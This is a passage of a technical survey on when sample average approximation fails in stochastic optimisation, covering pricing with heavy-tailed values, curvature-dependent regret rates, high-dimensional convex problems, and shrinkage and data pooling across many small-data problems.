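The data are more informative if the distribution has already been drifting. If the shop's mean demand rises by 0.5 units a week, SAA applied to the last 52 weeks has an expected regret of about 5.6, mostly because the older demands are too low. Using only the last 18 weeks cuts this to about 2.1, although the sampling error is larger. For binary classification, *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a method for selecting how much past data to use without knowing the speed of the drift. Its error bound is at most a logarithmic factor worse than the best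 earlier one. However, it is designed for the most recent distribution, so it doesn't protect against a change that hasn't started.

*Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) combines recent data with robustness for a newsvendor facing drifting demand. It gives each past demand a weight and puts a type-2 Wasserstein ball around the weighted data, or uses the overlap of several balls. The newsvendor chooses the weights and radii that would have had the lowest total cost over the last 30 orders. This choice assumes that demand will keep drifting as it has.

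*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) also covers learning the radius from data. In a test with a target reliability of 95%, one method reached 94.7% on new cases that resembled the old ones, but only 19.4% when its forecasting model was wrong. In another test, two adaptive methods widened the radius after an abrupt change and narrowed it again later. A decision made just before such a change would still have had the narrower radius.

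Part of the analysis in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) uses a rule that needs no radius. The skier never buys if at least a third of the predicted probability is on trips of B days or less, and otherwise buys at once. Suppose the skier never buys and the trip lasts T days, with T above B. Renting then costs T − B more than buying at once, which is the best choice in hindsight. Because at least a third of the predicted probability was on trips of B days or less, the Wasserstein distance between the prediction and the actual trip length is at least (T − B)/3. The extra cost is therefore at most three times the prediction's error, and a similar argument covers the case where the skier buys at once.

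This guarantee is useful only if the prediction is nearly certain, because the error is measured against a single trip. For the earlier mix of 50-day and 1,000-day trips, the rule alone would never buy and would cost 287.5 on average, compared with 75 for SAA, even though the predicted distribution is exactly right. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) instead picks the purchase day at random from a distribution based on the prediction. In a simulation with B = 50 and trips of about 90 days, this method's cost rose only mildly as the prediction error grew.

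## When do rare large values defeat SAA?

SAA fails when one or two unusually large samples can move the decision far and the new decision performs badly. In pricing, SAA's regret can then stay above a fixed level however many samples the seller has, even though past and future buyers come from the same distribution. Rules that give the largest samples less influence can do much better in such cases. In many other problems, including the newsvendor, rare large values do little harm.

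### A price that only two buyers support

In the previous section's pricing problem, SAA failed because buyers' values changed after the seller collected the data, but here they stay the same. A price p earns, on average, p times the probability of a sale. SAA picks the price with the highest average revenue over the n recorded values, a method auction researchers call empirical revenue maximisation.

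*On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) constructs a distribution in which buyers' values are 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on without end. The probability that a buyer's value is at least 4^k is 1/(2 · 4^k) for k ≥ 1. A price of 1 sells to everyone and earns 1, while every higher price 4^k earns 1/2 on average. The oracle therefore charges 1, and a seller who charges any higher value has a regret of 1/2.

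Suppose the seller has 4^k samples. On average, half a buyer in the sample has a value of at least 4^k. If two buyers do, the average revenue from that price is 4^k · 2/4^k = 2, which beats the 1 that the price of 1 earns in every sample, so SAA picks a wrong price. For large k, the number of such buyers nearly follows a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of rare events) with mean 1/2, so

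P(at least two such buyers) ≈ 1 − e^(−1/2) − ½ · e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.090.

The exact probability is 7.9% with 4 samples, 8.8% with 16 and 9.0% with 64, so SAA's expected regret at these sample sizes settles at 0.045 or more.

SAA also fails at the sample sizes in between. If n is at least 4^k but below 4^(k+1), a single buyer with a value of at least 4^(k+1) makes the price 4^(k+1) look worth more than 1. The chance that the sample contains such a buyer is at least 1 − e^(−1/8), or about 11.8%, so SAA's expected regret is at least 0.058 for every n.

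More data doesn't help because the seller multiplies any error in the estimated fraction of buyers who would pay a price by that price. With 4,096 samples, the seller knows almost exactly how many buyers would pay 4, but has seen only one or two, or none, who would pay 4,096. With a million samples, the same is true of a price of a million. The average value in this distribution is infinite.

This failure differs from an older obstacle to pricing. *Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and colleagues, 2018) describes a product worth 1/ε to a share ε of buyers and nothing to the rest. The oracle earns 1, but a seller with far fewer than 1/ε samples sees only zeros and can't guess the price. No policy has a useful worst-case guarantee, because an adversary can choose ε after seeing the sample size n. For any fixed ε, however, SAA soon finds the right price. Hanneke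 and colleagues prove that SAA's regret shrinks exponentially if there are finitely many possible values, and faster than 1/√n if values have an upper limit. In their example with the values 4^k, SAA fails even though the distribution stays fixed, while other rules succeed.

### Ignoring prices with little support

The simplest repair is to cap the price. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if the seller applies SAA only to prices up to log n, regret goes to zero for every distribution of values. The share of samples above a price differs from the true probability by at most about 1/√n, for all prices at once, so the estimated revenue of any price up to log n is off by at most about (log n)/√n. With 256 samples, the cap is 5.5, which leaves only the prices 1 and 4 in the example. SAA picks 4 only if more than 64 buyers have a value of at least 4. The expected number is 32, so this practically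 never happens.

The result doesn't show how quickly regret falls, and the cap depends on the currency unit. If the best price is 100, the cap doesn't reach it until n is about 10^43. A faster-growing cap is more practical, and Hanneke and colleagues show that a suitable one brings the rate arbitrarily close to 1/√n if some finite price is optimal. If no finite price is optimal, no rule can guarantee any rate. This is the case when, for example, a share 1/(p + 1) of buyers have values of at least p, because a price of p then earns p/(p + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. With these buyers, a seller who charges log n has a regret of 0.13 with 1,000 samples and 0.07 with a million.

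Another approach is to rule out prices that few buyers would pay. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* (Deng, Lavi and colleagues, 2020) defines the guarded version of SAA, which it credits to Dhangwatnotai and colleagues. The seller excludes the highest c · n of the n values as candidate prices but still counts those buyers as customers at lower prices.

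With 256 samples and c = 5%, the guard requires a price to have at least 13 supporting buyers. In the example, the seller then picks a wrong price only if at least 17 buyers have values of 16 or more, compared with an expected 8. This happens in 0.3% of data sets, whereas SAA without the guard picks a wrong price in about 19%.

On other distributions, a fixed guard can cause regret that does not vanish as n grows. Suppose 1% of buyers value a product at 400 and the rest at 1. A price of 400 earns 4 per buyer on average, but a seller with a 5% guard almost never charges it, however much data there is. The guarded share must therefore shrink as n grows, unless the seller knows something about the distribution.

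Hanneke and colleagues have a rule with a shrinking guard. The seller charges the highest recorded price p whose average revenue exceeds that of every lower recorded price p′ by more than

(p + p′) · f(n),

where f(n) goes to zero more slowly than 1/√n. If m buyers support p, its average revenue is p · m/n, so p can't pass the test unless m is above n · f(n). With 256 samples and f(n) = n^(−1/4), it needs more than 64 buyers. The margin is large enough to cover the errors in both estimated revenues, so a lucky price rarely passes. If values are separate numbers such as whole cents and some price is optimal, the regret shrinks almost exponentially.

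The choice of f strongly affects how many samples the margin rule needs. For the product with 1% of buyers at 400, SAA sets the price at 400 in more than 99% of cases with 1,000 samples. The margin rule needs about 300 million samples to do so with f(n) = n^(−1/4), and about 4 million with f(n) = (log n)/√n. A seller who protects against rare lucky samples also reacts slowly to a small group of buyers who really would pay a lot.

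### Regular distributions

Most research on pricing from samples assumes that the distribution is regular, meaning that revenue is a concave function of the probability of a sale. The distribution with values 4^k is not regular.

For regular distributions, a seller who charges the value of a single past buyer earns at least half the oracle's revenue on average, and Babaioff and colleagues explain why. The probability of a sale at that price is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so the expected revenue is the area under the curve of revenue against sale probability. This curve is concave, so a triangle of the same width and height fits under it, and the triangle's area is half the peak revenue. Babaioff and colleagues also prove that SAA with two samples guarantees strictly more than half. With many samples, SAA's revenue approaches the oracle's for every regular distribution,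 although the guarded rule has a better worst case.

Even when the distribution is regular, a second sample can lower expected revenue, as it can in the newsvendor problem. Babaioff and colleagues use a distribution in which every price from 1 to 10 has an expected revenue of 1, and a tenth of buyers have values spread just above 10. With one sample, SAA charges the sampled value, which is above 10 with probability 0.1. On average, half of the top buyers then refuse, so the expected revenue is 0.95. With two samples, SAA charges the higher value if it is at least twice the lower one. With probability 0.16, one value is above 10 and the other is below 5, so SAA charges the higher value and, on average, half of the top buyers again refuse. After also accounting for the 1% chance that both values are above 10, the expected revenue is 0.917.

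Hanneke and colleagues quote the best possible worst-case rates from earlier work by Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden, leaving out logarithmic factors:

| Distribution of values | Best worst-case share of revenue lost |
|---|---|
| Regular | n^(−1/3) |
| Monotone hazard rate (tails no heavier than exponential) | n^(−2/3) |
| Between 1 and H | √(H/n) |

According to Deng and colleagues, the guarded rule with a suitable c attains the last two rates up to logarithmic factors.

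### Costs that change gradually

Pricing is vulnerable because revenue jumps when the price passes a buyer's value, and because the price has no limit. Oliveira and Thompson (2017), in *Sample average approximation with heavier tails I*, study problems without these two features. The decision lies in a bounded set, and changing it by one unit changes the cost by at most L(ξ), which depends on the uncertain quantity ξ. They prove that SAA's regret is then of order 1/√n, and that the probability of larger regret falls exponentially. L(ξ) may have heavy tails as long as its square has a finite mean, whereas earlier bounds of this type needed much lighter tails. However, the new bounds depend on quantities computed from the sample, so a single extreme observation can make them much looser.

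For the newsvendor, L is the larger of b and h, whatever the demand. The guarantee therefore still holds under heavy-tailed demand if the order has an upper limit.

A bound of order 1/√n still allows rare large values to do damage in problems where the regret could shrink much faster.

### How curvature turns estimation error into regret

Yang and Yuan (2026), in *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, study how to choose a vector w from a bounded convex set to maximise the expected value of w · x, where x is a random vector with unknown mean μ. For example, w could be a portfolio and x the returns. The oracle maximises w · μ, and SAA uses the sample mean in place of μ.

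Suppose w has two components, the feasible set is the disc of radius 1, and μ = (1, 0). The oracle decision is w = (1, 0). If the second component of the sample mean is off by a small error e, SAA's decision moves about e along the circle, so its regret is about e²/2. Since e is about 1/√n, the regret is of order 1/n.

Now replace the disc with the set of all w for which

|w₁|^(4/3) + |w₂|^(4/3) ≤ 1.

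This is a diamond with rounded sides, and its boundary bends sharply at the four tips. With the same μ, the oracle decision is the tip (1, 0). An error of e now moves the second component of SAA's decision by only about e³, and the regret is about ¾ · e⁴, which is of order 1/n².

The rate also depends on where μ is. If μ points diagonally, the boundary near the best decision curves like a circle, and the regret is again of order 1/n. If μ is within about 1/√n of zero, the data don't determine its direction. SAA may then choose a decision on the wrong side of the set, making the regret about the length of μ, or 1/√n.

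Yang and Yuan simulated all three cases on this set with normal data and up to 4,096 samples:

| Mean μ | Shape of the problem | Predicted regret | Exponent in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near (0, 0) | All decisions almost equally good | n^(−1/2) | −0.50 |
| Near (0.84, 0.84) | Ordinary curve | n^(−1) | −0.99 |
| Near (1, 0) | Sharp tip | n^(−2) | −2.01 |

More generally, suppose the boundary drops by order z^(1+β) at distance z from its highest point in the direction of μ. The regret is then of order n^(−(1+β)/(2β)). The disc has β = 1 and the sharp tip has β = 1/3. A flatter boundary has a larger β, which brings the rate closer to n^(−1/2). At the corner of a square, SAA's regret shrinks exponentially, provided no component of μ is zero.

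With normal data, SAA attains the best possible rate in all these power-law cases, without using β. If the boundary has ordinary curvature, SAA also attains the best constant, in line with Lam's theorem. For the diagonal case, the predicted regret is 1.061/n, and the simulation with 4,096 samples gave 1.060/n. A rule designed for μ in a small known region can do slightly better, but this advantage vanishes as the region gets larger.

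### One observation of size n

The result changes if the true distribution can have slightly heavier tails. In Yang and Yuan's main example, the set is the rounded diamond. Under a reference distribution P, x₁ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and x₂ has a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|z|). The mean is (1, 0), so the best decision is at a tip. They then consider every distribution Q with

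KL(Q, P) ≤ M²/(2n),

for a fixed M. These distributions are so close to P that n samples can't reliably tell them apart. The measure of a rule is its largest expected regret over this set.

Under the Laplace distribution, |x₂| lies between n and n + 1 with probability about e^(−n). An adversary can raise this probability to about M²/(4n²), split equally between positive and negative values so that the mean stays at (1, 0). The KL divergence is roughly the added probability times n, or M²/(4n), which is within the limit.

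With n samples, the chance of seeing one of these values is about M²/(4n). One such value moves the sample mean of x₂ by about 1, so the sample mean is near (1, 1) or (1, −1). SAA then picks about (0.59, 0.59) or (0.59, −0.59) instead of (1, 0), and its regret is 0.41. The expected regret is about 0.10 · M²/n, far more than the 1/n² that is possible.

Truncated SAA fixes this by limiting every component of each observation to log²(n + 1) in absolute value before averaging. With 4,096 samples the limit is 69, so one observation can move the mean by at most 0.017, less than the ordinary sampling error of 0.022. The Laplace distribution practically never produces a value above 69, so truncation almost never alters Laplace samples. Yang and Yuan prove that truncated SAA has regret of order 1/n² over the whole set of nearby distributions, which is the best possible rate. The rule doesn't use P,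 but it does depend on the units and on where zero is. This doesn't affect the rate but could matter in a small sample.

They also simulated sets with other shapes, where an error of e costs about e^α. The table uses the adversary's distribution with M = 4:

| α | SAA's regret | Truncated SAA's regret | Ratio of the two at n = 4,096 | Ratio for large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/4) | 1.22 | 1 |
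| 2 | 1/n | 1/n | 2.21 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 1/n | 1/n² | 765 | Grows like n |

In the last row, SAA's regret was 0.00041, about 800 times truncated SAA's regret of 0.0000005, but still small in absolute terms.

The general pattern depends on how heavy the tails are. If the tails of P fall like e^(−|z|^ζ) for some ζ of at least 1, SAA's worst regret is at most of order

n^(−α/2) + n^(−ζ).

SAA keeps the best rate if α is at most 2ζ. Laplace tails have ζ = 1, so SAA keeps its 1/n rate under ordinary curvature (α = 2), though its constant can be larger. Normal tails have ζ = 2, so SAA keeps its rate even at the sharp tip. SAA loses its rate only when the decision problem is so easy that the best achievable regret is smaller than the regret that one rare observation can cause.

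### Why the normal limit hides the failure

The central limit theorem does not show this failure, because events whose probability goes to zero do not affect a limiting distribution. The ordinary mean and the truncated mean have the same normal limit, even under the adversary's distribution. With 4,096 samples and M = 4, a huge value occurs in only about 0.1% of data sets, and in nearly all the others the two rules make the same decision.

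Almost all the expected regret comes from rare huge values. The probability of a huge value shrinks like 1/n, but the regret when one occurs stays at 0.41, so these values contribute expected regret of order 1/n. The remaining cases contribute only order 1/n². The missing condition is uniform integrability, which means roughly that rare outcomes contribute only a negligible share of the average.

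A decision maker who cares about typical regret would therefore see no difference between the two rules. Nor would there be a difference under the Laplace distribution itself, because a value of size n then has a probability of about e^(−n). The adversary must change the distribution as n grows, whereas in the pricing example SAA fails at every sample size under one fixed distribution, which makes the pricing failure more serious.

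### Dividing by a curvature near zero

Jiang and Pananjady (2026), in *Instance-optimal stochastic convex optimization*, give an example in which SAA's expected squared error is infinite even though all the data are normal. The cost of a decision x is

½ · a · x² + b · x,

where a is normal with mean 1 and b is normal with mean −1, both with variance 1 and independent. The expected cost is ½x² − x, so the best decision is x = 1. With sample means ā and b̄, the SAA decision is

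x = −b̄/ā.

The sampled curvature ā is normal with mean 1 and variance 1/n. It can be close to zero, which makes x very large, or negative, in which case the average cost has no minimum and the formula gives its maximum. Because the density of ā is positive at zero, the expected value of 1/ā² is infinite. The regret is half the squared error, so SAA's expected regret is infinite for every n.

For large n, the error is again approximately normal, with variance 2/n, which suggests a regret of about 1/n. The chance of a negative curvature is 16% with one sample, 2.3% with four and 0.13% with nine. With 100 samples it is below 10^(−22), too small to see in practice. If the decision maker also limits x to a range such as −10 to 10, the expected regret is finite and close to 1/n. At moderate sample sizes, I think the infinite average regret is more a warning about unlimited decisions than about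 SAA.

The problem matters in practice if the curvature is noisy. If a has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the chance of a negative sampled curvature is 16% with 100 samples and 2.3% with 400. Other methods can't fully avoid this difficulty. Jiang and Pananjady show that distinguishing a curvature of μ from zero takes about ζ²/μ² samples, where ζ is the standard deviation of the noise, or about 100 samples here.

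Above that threshold, the choice of method matters. Averaged stochastic approximation, a common alternative to SAA, adjusts x a little after each sample and then averages all the values of x. For large n, its expected squared error reaches the value that the normal limit predicts, but this can take a very large number of samples. In a two-dimensional example with ζ² = 20, its errors began to look normal only after about a million samples. Jiang and Pananjady's method, VISOR, also reduces the noise in each adjustment. In the same family of problems, it comes within a constant factor of the best possible error once n is of order ζ², up to logarithmic factors.

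## What goes wrong with many unknowns and few samples of each?

When a single decision has many dimensions, SAA may need a number of samples proportional to the dimension. Adding a small penalty on the size of the decision removes that dependence. When there are thousands of separate unknowns with a few observations of each, SAA tends to choose the options with the noisiest data. Shrinking the estimates or pooling data across problems then helps, but an ambiguity set helps only if its shape suits the problem.

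### Directions that no sample has tested

In stochastic convex optimisation, the decision x is a point in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, such as the coefficients of a model with d inputs. Each sample gives a convex cost function of x, and moving x by one unit changes the cost by at most 1. Several methods reach a regret of ε with about 1/ε² samples, however large d is. But Feldman (2016) proved in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that SAA may need a number of samples proportional to d.

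The proof uses the fact that a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of very different directions. In 120 dimensions, one can find 2²⁰ directions (about a million) that are all at least 60 degrees apart. In each sample, a separate coin toss decides whether each direction is active. The cost of x is

max(½, the largest w · x over all active directions w).

The decision x = 0 always costs ½, and no decision can cost less. Moving one unit in direction w costs 1 if w is active and ½ if it is not, so the expected cost is ¾ and the regret is ¼. But if w was inactive in every sample, the average cost of this move over the data is also ½, so SAA may choose it.

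With 20 samples, a given direction has a one in 2²⁰ chance of never being active. There are 2²⁰ directions, so the chance that at least one was never active is 63%. With ten samples, about a thousand directions are never active, and with 30 samples there are almost never any. In general, the failure occurs with probability above one half whenever n is at most d/6.

The number of samples SAA needs here is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of directions. If only the d coordinate axes could be active, it would need about log₂ d samples. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) uses this simpler version, in which 10 samples in 1,000 dimensions leave some axis untested 62% of the time. Earlier work by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also showed a logarithmic dependence on d. Feldman obtained a linear dependence by packing exponentially many directions into d dimensions.

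Feldman also proved versions of the result for smooth costs and for costs that a computer can evaluate quickly. If the costs stay between 0 and 1 but can be arbitrarily steep, SAA can fail in two dimensions with any number of samples. In this case the directions are points spaced evenly around a circle, and each active point adds a narrow spike to the cost. However many samples there are, an adversary can use enough points that one is active in none of them.

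### How many samples are always enough

Feldman showed that SAA can need about d/ε + 1/ε² samples to reach a regret of ε in d dimensions, while the best known guarantee required about d/ε². Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that this smaller number is enough, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 dimensions and a regret of 0.01, it is about 110,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The older bound gives 10 million, and methods whose sample requirement does not depend on the dimension need about 10,000.

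Their proof uses the gap between each sample's cost and its tangent at the oracle's decision, which is never negative because the costs are convex. In the simplest case, where the expected cost is flat at the oracle's decision, the average gap at another decision equals that decision's regret. A non-negative quantity with a true average of 2ε rarely has a sample average below ε when the number of samples is several times 1/ε. Similarly, it takes only about 1/ε tosses to tell a coin that lands heads with probability ε from one with probability 2ε, but about 1/ε² to tell ½ − ε from ½ + ε.

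About (1/ε)^d decisions are enough to approximate the ball, and ruling out every bad one among them takes about d/ε samples, up to a logarithmic factor. The tangents are linear in x, so their sampling error is about 1/√n in any dimension, and reducing it to ε adds about 1/ε² samples.

### When SAA has no good choice

In Feldman's example, x = 0 is also an SAA solution and has zero regret, so SAA fails only if it picks a bad solution from those that tie. Feldman left open whether SAA could fail without a tie. Burla and Livni (2026) showed in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that it can. They construct a problem with n samples and 6n dimensions. With probability at least one half, its SAA solution is unique and has regret above a fixed constant, as does every decision whose average cost on the samples is within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum.

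Burla and Livni break the tie in favour of the bad direction by splitting the decision into two parts. Each sample lowers the cost of moving the first part along that sample's own axis, so at the minimum the first part encodes which samples occurred. A linking term then lowers the cost if the second part points in a direction that those samples left untested. SAA's solution therefore moves in an untested direction, which has a high cost under the true distribution. The hard part of the proof is making the linking term convex. Adding a random tilt to the cost would also break the tie, but it wouldn't reliably favour the bad direction, because that direction depends on the data and the average of random tilts is close to its true value in every direction at once.

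The theorem shows that SAA can fail even when the problem is convex. Burla and Livni point out that it only proves one bad problem exists, so it doesn't show that ordinary problems behave this way. Their cost function is not smooth, and I doubt anything like the linking term would occur by accident in a real application.

### Why a penalty or a single pass avoids the problem

Suppose the decision maker adds (λ/2) · ‖x‖² to the average cost, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least λ everywhere. Replacing one of the n samples changes the slope of the average cost by at most 2/n, so it moves the minimiser by at most 2/(λn). The cost of the decision on any sample also changes by at most 2/(λn).

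This limits overfitting, because the expected difference between the true cost and the sample cost equals the expected change in a sample's cost when a fresh sample replaces it in the data. The penalty itself raises the cost by at most λ/2, so the expected regret is at most

λ/2 + 2/(λn).

The best λ is 2/√n, which gives a regret of at most 2/√n. With 10,000 samples the bound is 0.02, whatever the dimension. Burla and Livni credit the stability argument to Bousquet and Elisseeff. The result is consistent with Lam's theorem that a penalty can't improve on SAA's leading regret, because that theorem assumes the dimension stays fixed as n grows.

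The penalised problem also has to be solved accurately. In an example from *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*, with λ = 0.1, a solver that stops within 0.001 of the lowest sample cost can return a decision whose true penalised cost is 0.07 above the minimum. The type of penalty matters too. Feldman proved that penalising the sum of the absolute values of x doesn't help in general, because that penalty is linear as long as no component changes sign, and a linear term in the cost can cancel it.

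Stochastic gradient descent avoids the problem without a penalty term. It is the averaged stochastic approximation of the previous section, starting at x = 0 and taking one step of size 1/√n down the slope of each sample's cost in turn. The decision at each step doesn't depend on the sample used in that step, so the slope of that sample's cost is an unbiased estimate of the true slope there. The expected regret is at most 1/√n in any dimension. In Feldman's example, every sample's cost is flat at x = 0, so the decision stays there.

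This protection comes from using each sample once. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the samples in every step. In *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Livni (2024) proved that with common settings its regret can be of order d/n + 1/√n, the same as SAA's worst case. Bassily and colleagues had shown that full-batch gradient descent can avoid the dependence on d, but only by taking about n² very small steps.

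### Choosing projects with unequal data

Many practical problems have thousands of separate unknowns instead of one complicated cost. Gupta and Rusmevichientong (2021), in *Small-Data, Large-Scale Linear Optimization with Uncertain Objectives*, use the term "small-data, large-scale regime" for problems with many unknowns and an imprecise estimate of each. Gupta (2021), in *Optimization in the Small-Data, Large-Scale Regime*, gives the example of a large online retailer where, even in the most popular categories, half of the products had fewer than ten sales in the last quarter. Large data sets can have the same problem. One collection of 25 million film ratings covers 62,000 films, and 60% of them have ten ratings or fewer.

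Suppose a foundation can fund 1,000 of 10,000 projects. Half of the projects have 16 trial results each, and the other half have one each. The random error in a single result has standard deviation 2, so the error in the average of 16 results has standard deviation 0.5. In both groups, the projects' true values, measured relative to the average project, are normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

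SAA funds the 1,000 projects with the highest observed averages, which are those above 2.12. They include 17.1% of the poorly measured projects but only 2.9% of the well-measured ones.

| Rule | Share of funded projects that are poorly measured | Predicted value per project | True value per project | Regret per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 86% | 3.21 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Fund only well-measured projects | 0% | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
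| Shrink each estimate | 14% | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.47 |
| Oracle | 50% | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |

SAA does worse than a rule that ignores half of the projects. Its predicted value is also nearly four times too high, because of the optimizer's curse. With 100,000 projects and money for 10,000, all the numbers in the table would be the same. SAA would improve only with more results for each project.

The shrinking rule multiplies each observed average by

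(variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of the error).

This factor is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for the well-measured projects and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for the others. A project with a single result of 4 gets an estimate of 0.8, and one whose 16 results average 1.5 gets 1.2. SAA would rank the first project higher. Shrinking the averages reverses the order and cuts the regret by 47%.

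The foundation can estimate the variance of the true values from the data. Among the 5,000 well-measured projects, the variance of the observed averages is about 1.25, and subtracting the error variance of 0.25 leaves 1. This estimate is typically off by about 0.025. By contrast, in the earlier example with a single estimate, it wasn't possible to determine the best amount of shrinking from one data set.

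Gupta gives a more extreme example. Half of the projects are worth 1 each, and their observed values have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other half are worth 0, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10. SAA funds the top 1% by observed value, which puts the cutoff at about 20.5. The valuable projects practically never reach it, so SAA earns almost nothing, while picking projects at random earns half of what the oracle does.

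No rule can match the oracle when there are many unknowns and few samples of each. Gupta and Rusmevichientong consider projects worth 1 or −1, each measured with an error of 1, with no limit on how many can be funded. Every rule earns less than 84.2% of the oracle's value in at least one case. If half of the projects are worth 1, funding every project with a positive measurement earns about 68%. Gupta and Rusmevichientong therefore compare rules with the best one in a class, such as all rules that shrink the estimates by some amount. For two such classes, their method's shortfall against the best rule falls exponentially as the number of unknowns grows, even if the amount of data on each stays fixed.

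### Pooling data from unrelated problems

*Data-Pooling in Stochastic Optimization* (Gupta and Kallus, 2019) extends shrinkage to stock levels, vehicle routes and other decisions. Gupta and Kallus simulated 10,000 newsvendor problems with a critical quantile of 0.9 and 20 recorded demands for each product. Pooling the data reduced regret by over 80% compared with solving each problem by SAA, even though the samples for one product contained no information about any other.

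The reason is easiest to see when the shop estimates each product's mean demand under squared error. Suppose it has five weeks of data per product, and weekly demand has a standard deviation of 20. The sample mean has an average squared error of 400/5 = 80. The shop also has a common guess, called an anchor, of 90 units for every product. The average squared difference between the true means and the anchor is 100.

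Pooling adds α imaginary observations of 90, the anchor, to each product's N real ones. The best α is the variance of demand divided by the average squared distance of the products' true means from the anchor, here 400/100 = 4. Each product's estimate becomes 5/9 of its own sample mean plus 4/9 of 90, and the average squared error falls from 80 to 44. Pooling with the best α always reduces this average error, but a poor anchor makes the gain small. If the average squared distance were 10,000, the best α would be 0.04 and the error would fall by only 0.6.

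The data for one product give no information about another product's mean, but together they show how noisy the sample means are and how far the true means lie from the anchor, which is enough to choose α. The estimate can still get worse for individual products. Here it does so for those whose mean is more than 16.7 units from 90, about 9% of them if the distances are normally distributed. The idea goes back to Charles Stein, who proved in 1956 that for three or more normal means with known variance, a pooled estimate always has a lower total expected squared error than the separate sample means.

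For other costs, Gupta and Kallus use an algorithm called Shrunken-SAA:

1. Choose an anchor distribution, for example the average of all the data sets.
2. For each candidate α, and for each recorded demand, leave that demand out, add α imaginary observations from the anchor to the rest of that product's data, and apply SAA.
3. Measure the cost of the resulting order on the demand that was left out, and add up these costs over all products.
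4. Pick the α with the lowest total, and solve every problem again with all its data.

With pooling, each decision fits its own data less well but is also less sensitive to any single observation. Gupta and Kallus show that the second effect can outweigh the first when each problem has little data. For many types of problem, they prove that the algorithm finds the best α as the number of problems grows, if the uncertain quantities take finitely many values and the amount of data per problem is random. The algorithm also helped in tests on sales data from a European drug store chain when each product had little or a moderate amount of data.

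Pooling doesn't always help. Suppose demand is 0 or 1 and the critical quantile is 0.5. If a demand of 1 is more likely than 0 for every product, the best order is always 1. Pooling towards an anchor that favours 0 can only change orders from 1 to 0, which makes them worse.

In other cases, pooling helps even though the products look very different. Suppose the critical quantile is 0.9 and every product has a demand of 100 with probability 0.15. Otherwise its demand is a lower number, which varies from 2 to 99 across products. The best order is 100 for all of them. With 20 samples, SAA orders too little 40% of the time, because it orders 100 only if at least three samples are 100. Suppose we add α imaginary observations from an anchor that gives 100 a probability of 0.15 and 1 a probability of 0.85. Every order is then 100 if α is more than 40. A shop that chose α by comparing mean demands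 would give the anchor a weight of less than 1%, and its orders would still be too low 18% of the time.

With many uncertain parameters, extreme sample values often determine the SAA solution. In *Uses of Sub-sample Estimates to Reduce Errors in Stochastic Optimization Models*, Birge (2023) instead solves the problem on several parts of the data and combines the solutions, which can give a better decision than solving it once on the full sample.

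### Correcting the predicted value

To choose between rules, a decision maker has to estimate how well each will do. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) shows how hard this is in an example with 100 projects, of which 14 are worth 1 and 86 are worth −1. Each project is measured three times, with a variance of 2, and SAA funds every project whose average is positive.

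| Estimate of SAA's total value | Average result |
|---|---|
| Value on the data | 18.36 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | −1.86 |
| Corrected value | 2.95 |
| True value | 2.97 |

Leave-one-out cross-validation chooses projects using two of the three measurements and tests the choice on the third. It accurately estimates the value of SAA with two measurements, −1.87. But the decision maker will use SAA with all three, and the third measurement makes a large difference, so the estimate wrongly suggests that funding nothing would be better.

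The correction keeps all the data. If the measurement errors are normal, a result known as Stein's lemma implies that the value on the data is too high, on average, by the sum over all projects of

(error variance) × (average rate at which the decision on the project rises with its estimate).

In the example, the decision jumps from 0 to 1 when the estimate passes zero, so the average rate is the probability density of the estimate at zero, which is 0.231 for every project. The error variance of an average of three measurements is 2/3, so the total correction is 100 · 0.231 · 2/3 = 15.4. Subtracting this from 18.36 gives 2.97 after rounding.

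In practice, the decision maker has to estimate this rate. Gupta and Rusmevichientong move each estimate up and down by a small amount h and solve the problem again. A small h gives little bias but a noisy result, because few estimates are close enough to zero for the decision to change (only about five of the 100 when h = 0.1). Gupta and colleagues instead estimate how the best value on the data would change if the data were noisier, which varies more smoothly. In a case study of ambulance dispatch to cardiac arrests in Ontario, this method predicted performance more accurately than cross-validation and found better policies. Its guarantees require roughly normal errors and problems that nearly separate into many small ones.

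Shrunken-SAA also relies on leaving out observations, yet it chooses well. Gupta explains that when the amount of data per problem is suitably random, this kind of cross-validation misestimates the performance of every candidate rule by the same unknown factor, so it still ranks the rules correctly.

### Which ambiguity sets help

In Feldman's example, a KL or chi-squared ball that only reweights the recorded samples doesn't help. An untested direction has a loss of ½ in every sample, so its loss is ½ under every reweighting and it still ties with x = 0. A ball in the reverse divergence can give weight to unseen outcomes, which raises the worst-case loss of the untested direction above ½, so x = 0 is correctly preferred. In regression, a Wasserstein ball penalises the size of the coefficients, so it can act much like the penalty described above.

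The simplest robust rule for the foundation uses a Wasserstein ball that treats all projects alike. It lowers a portfolio's predicted value by the radius times √1000, the length of the vector that represents 1,000 funded projects. This deduction is the same for every portfolio, so the foundation funds the same projects as under SAA, whatever the radius.

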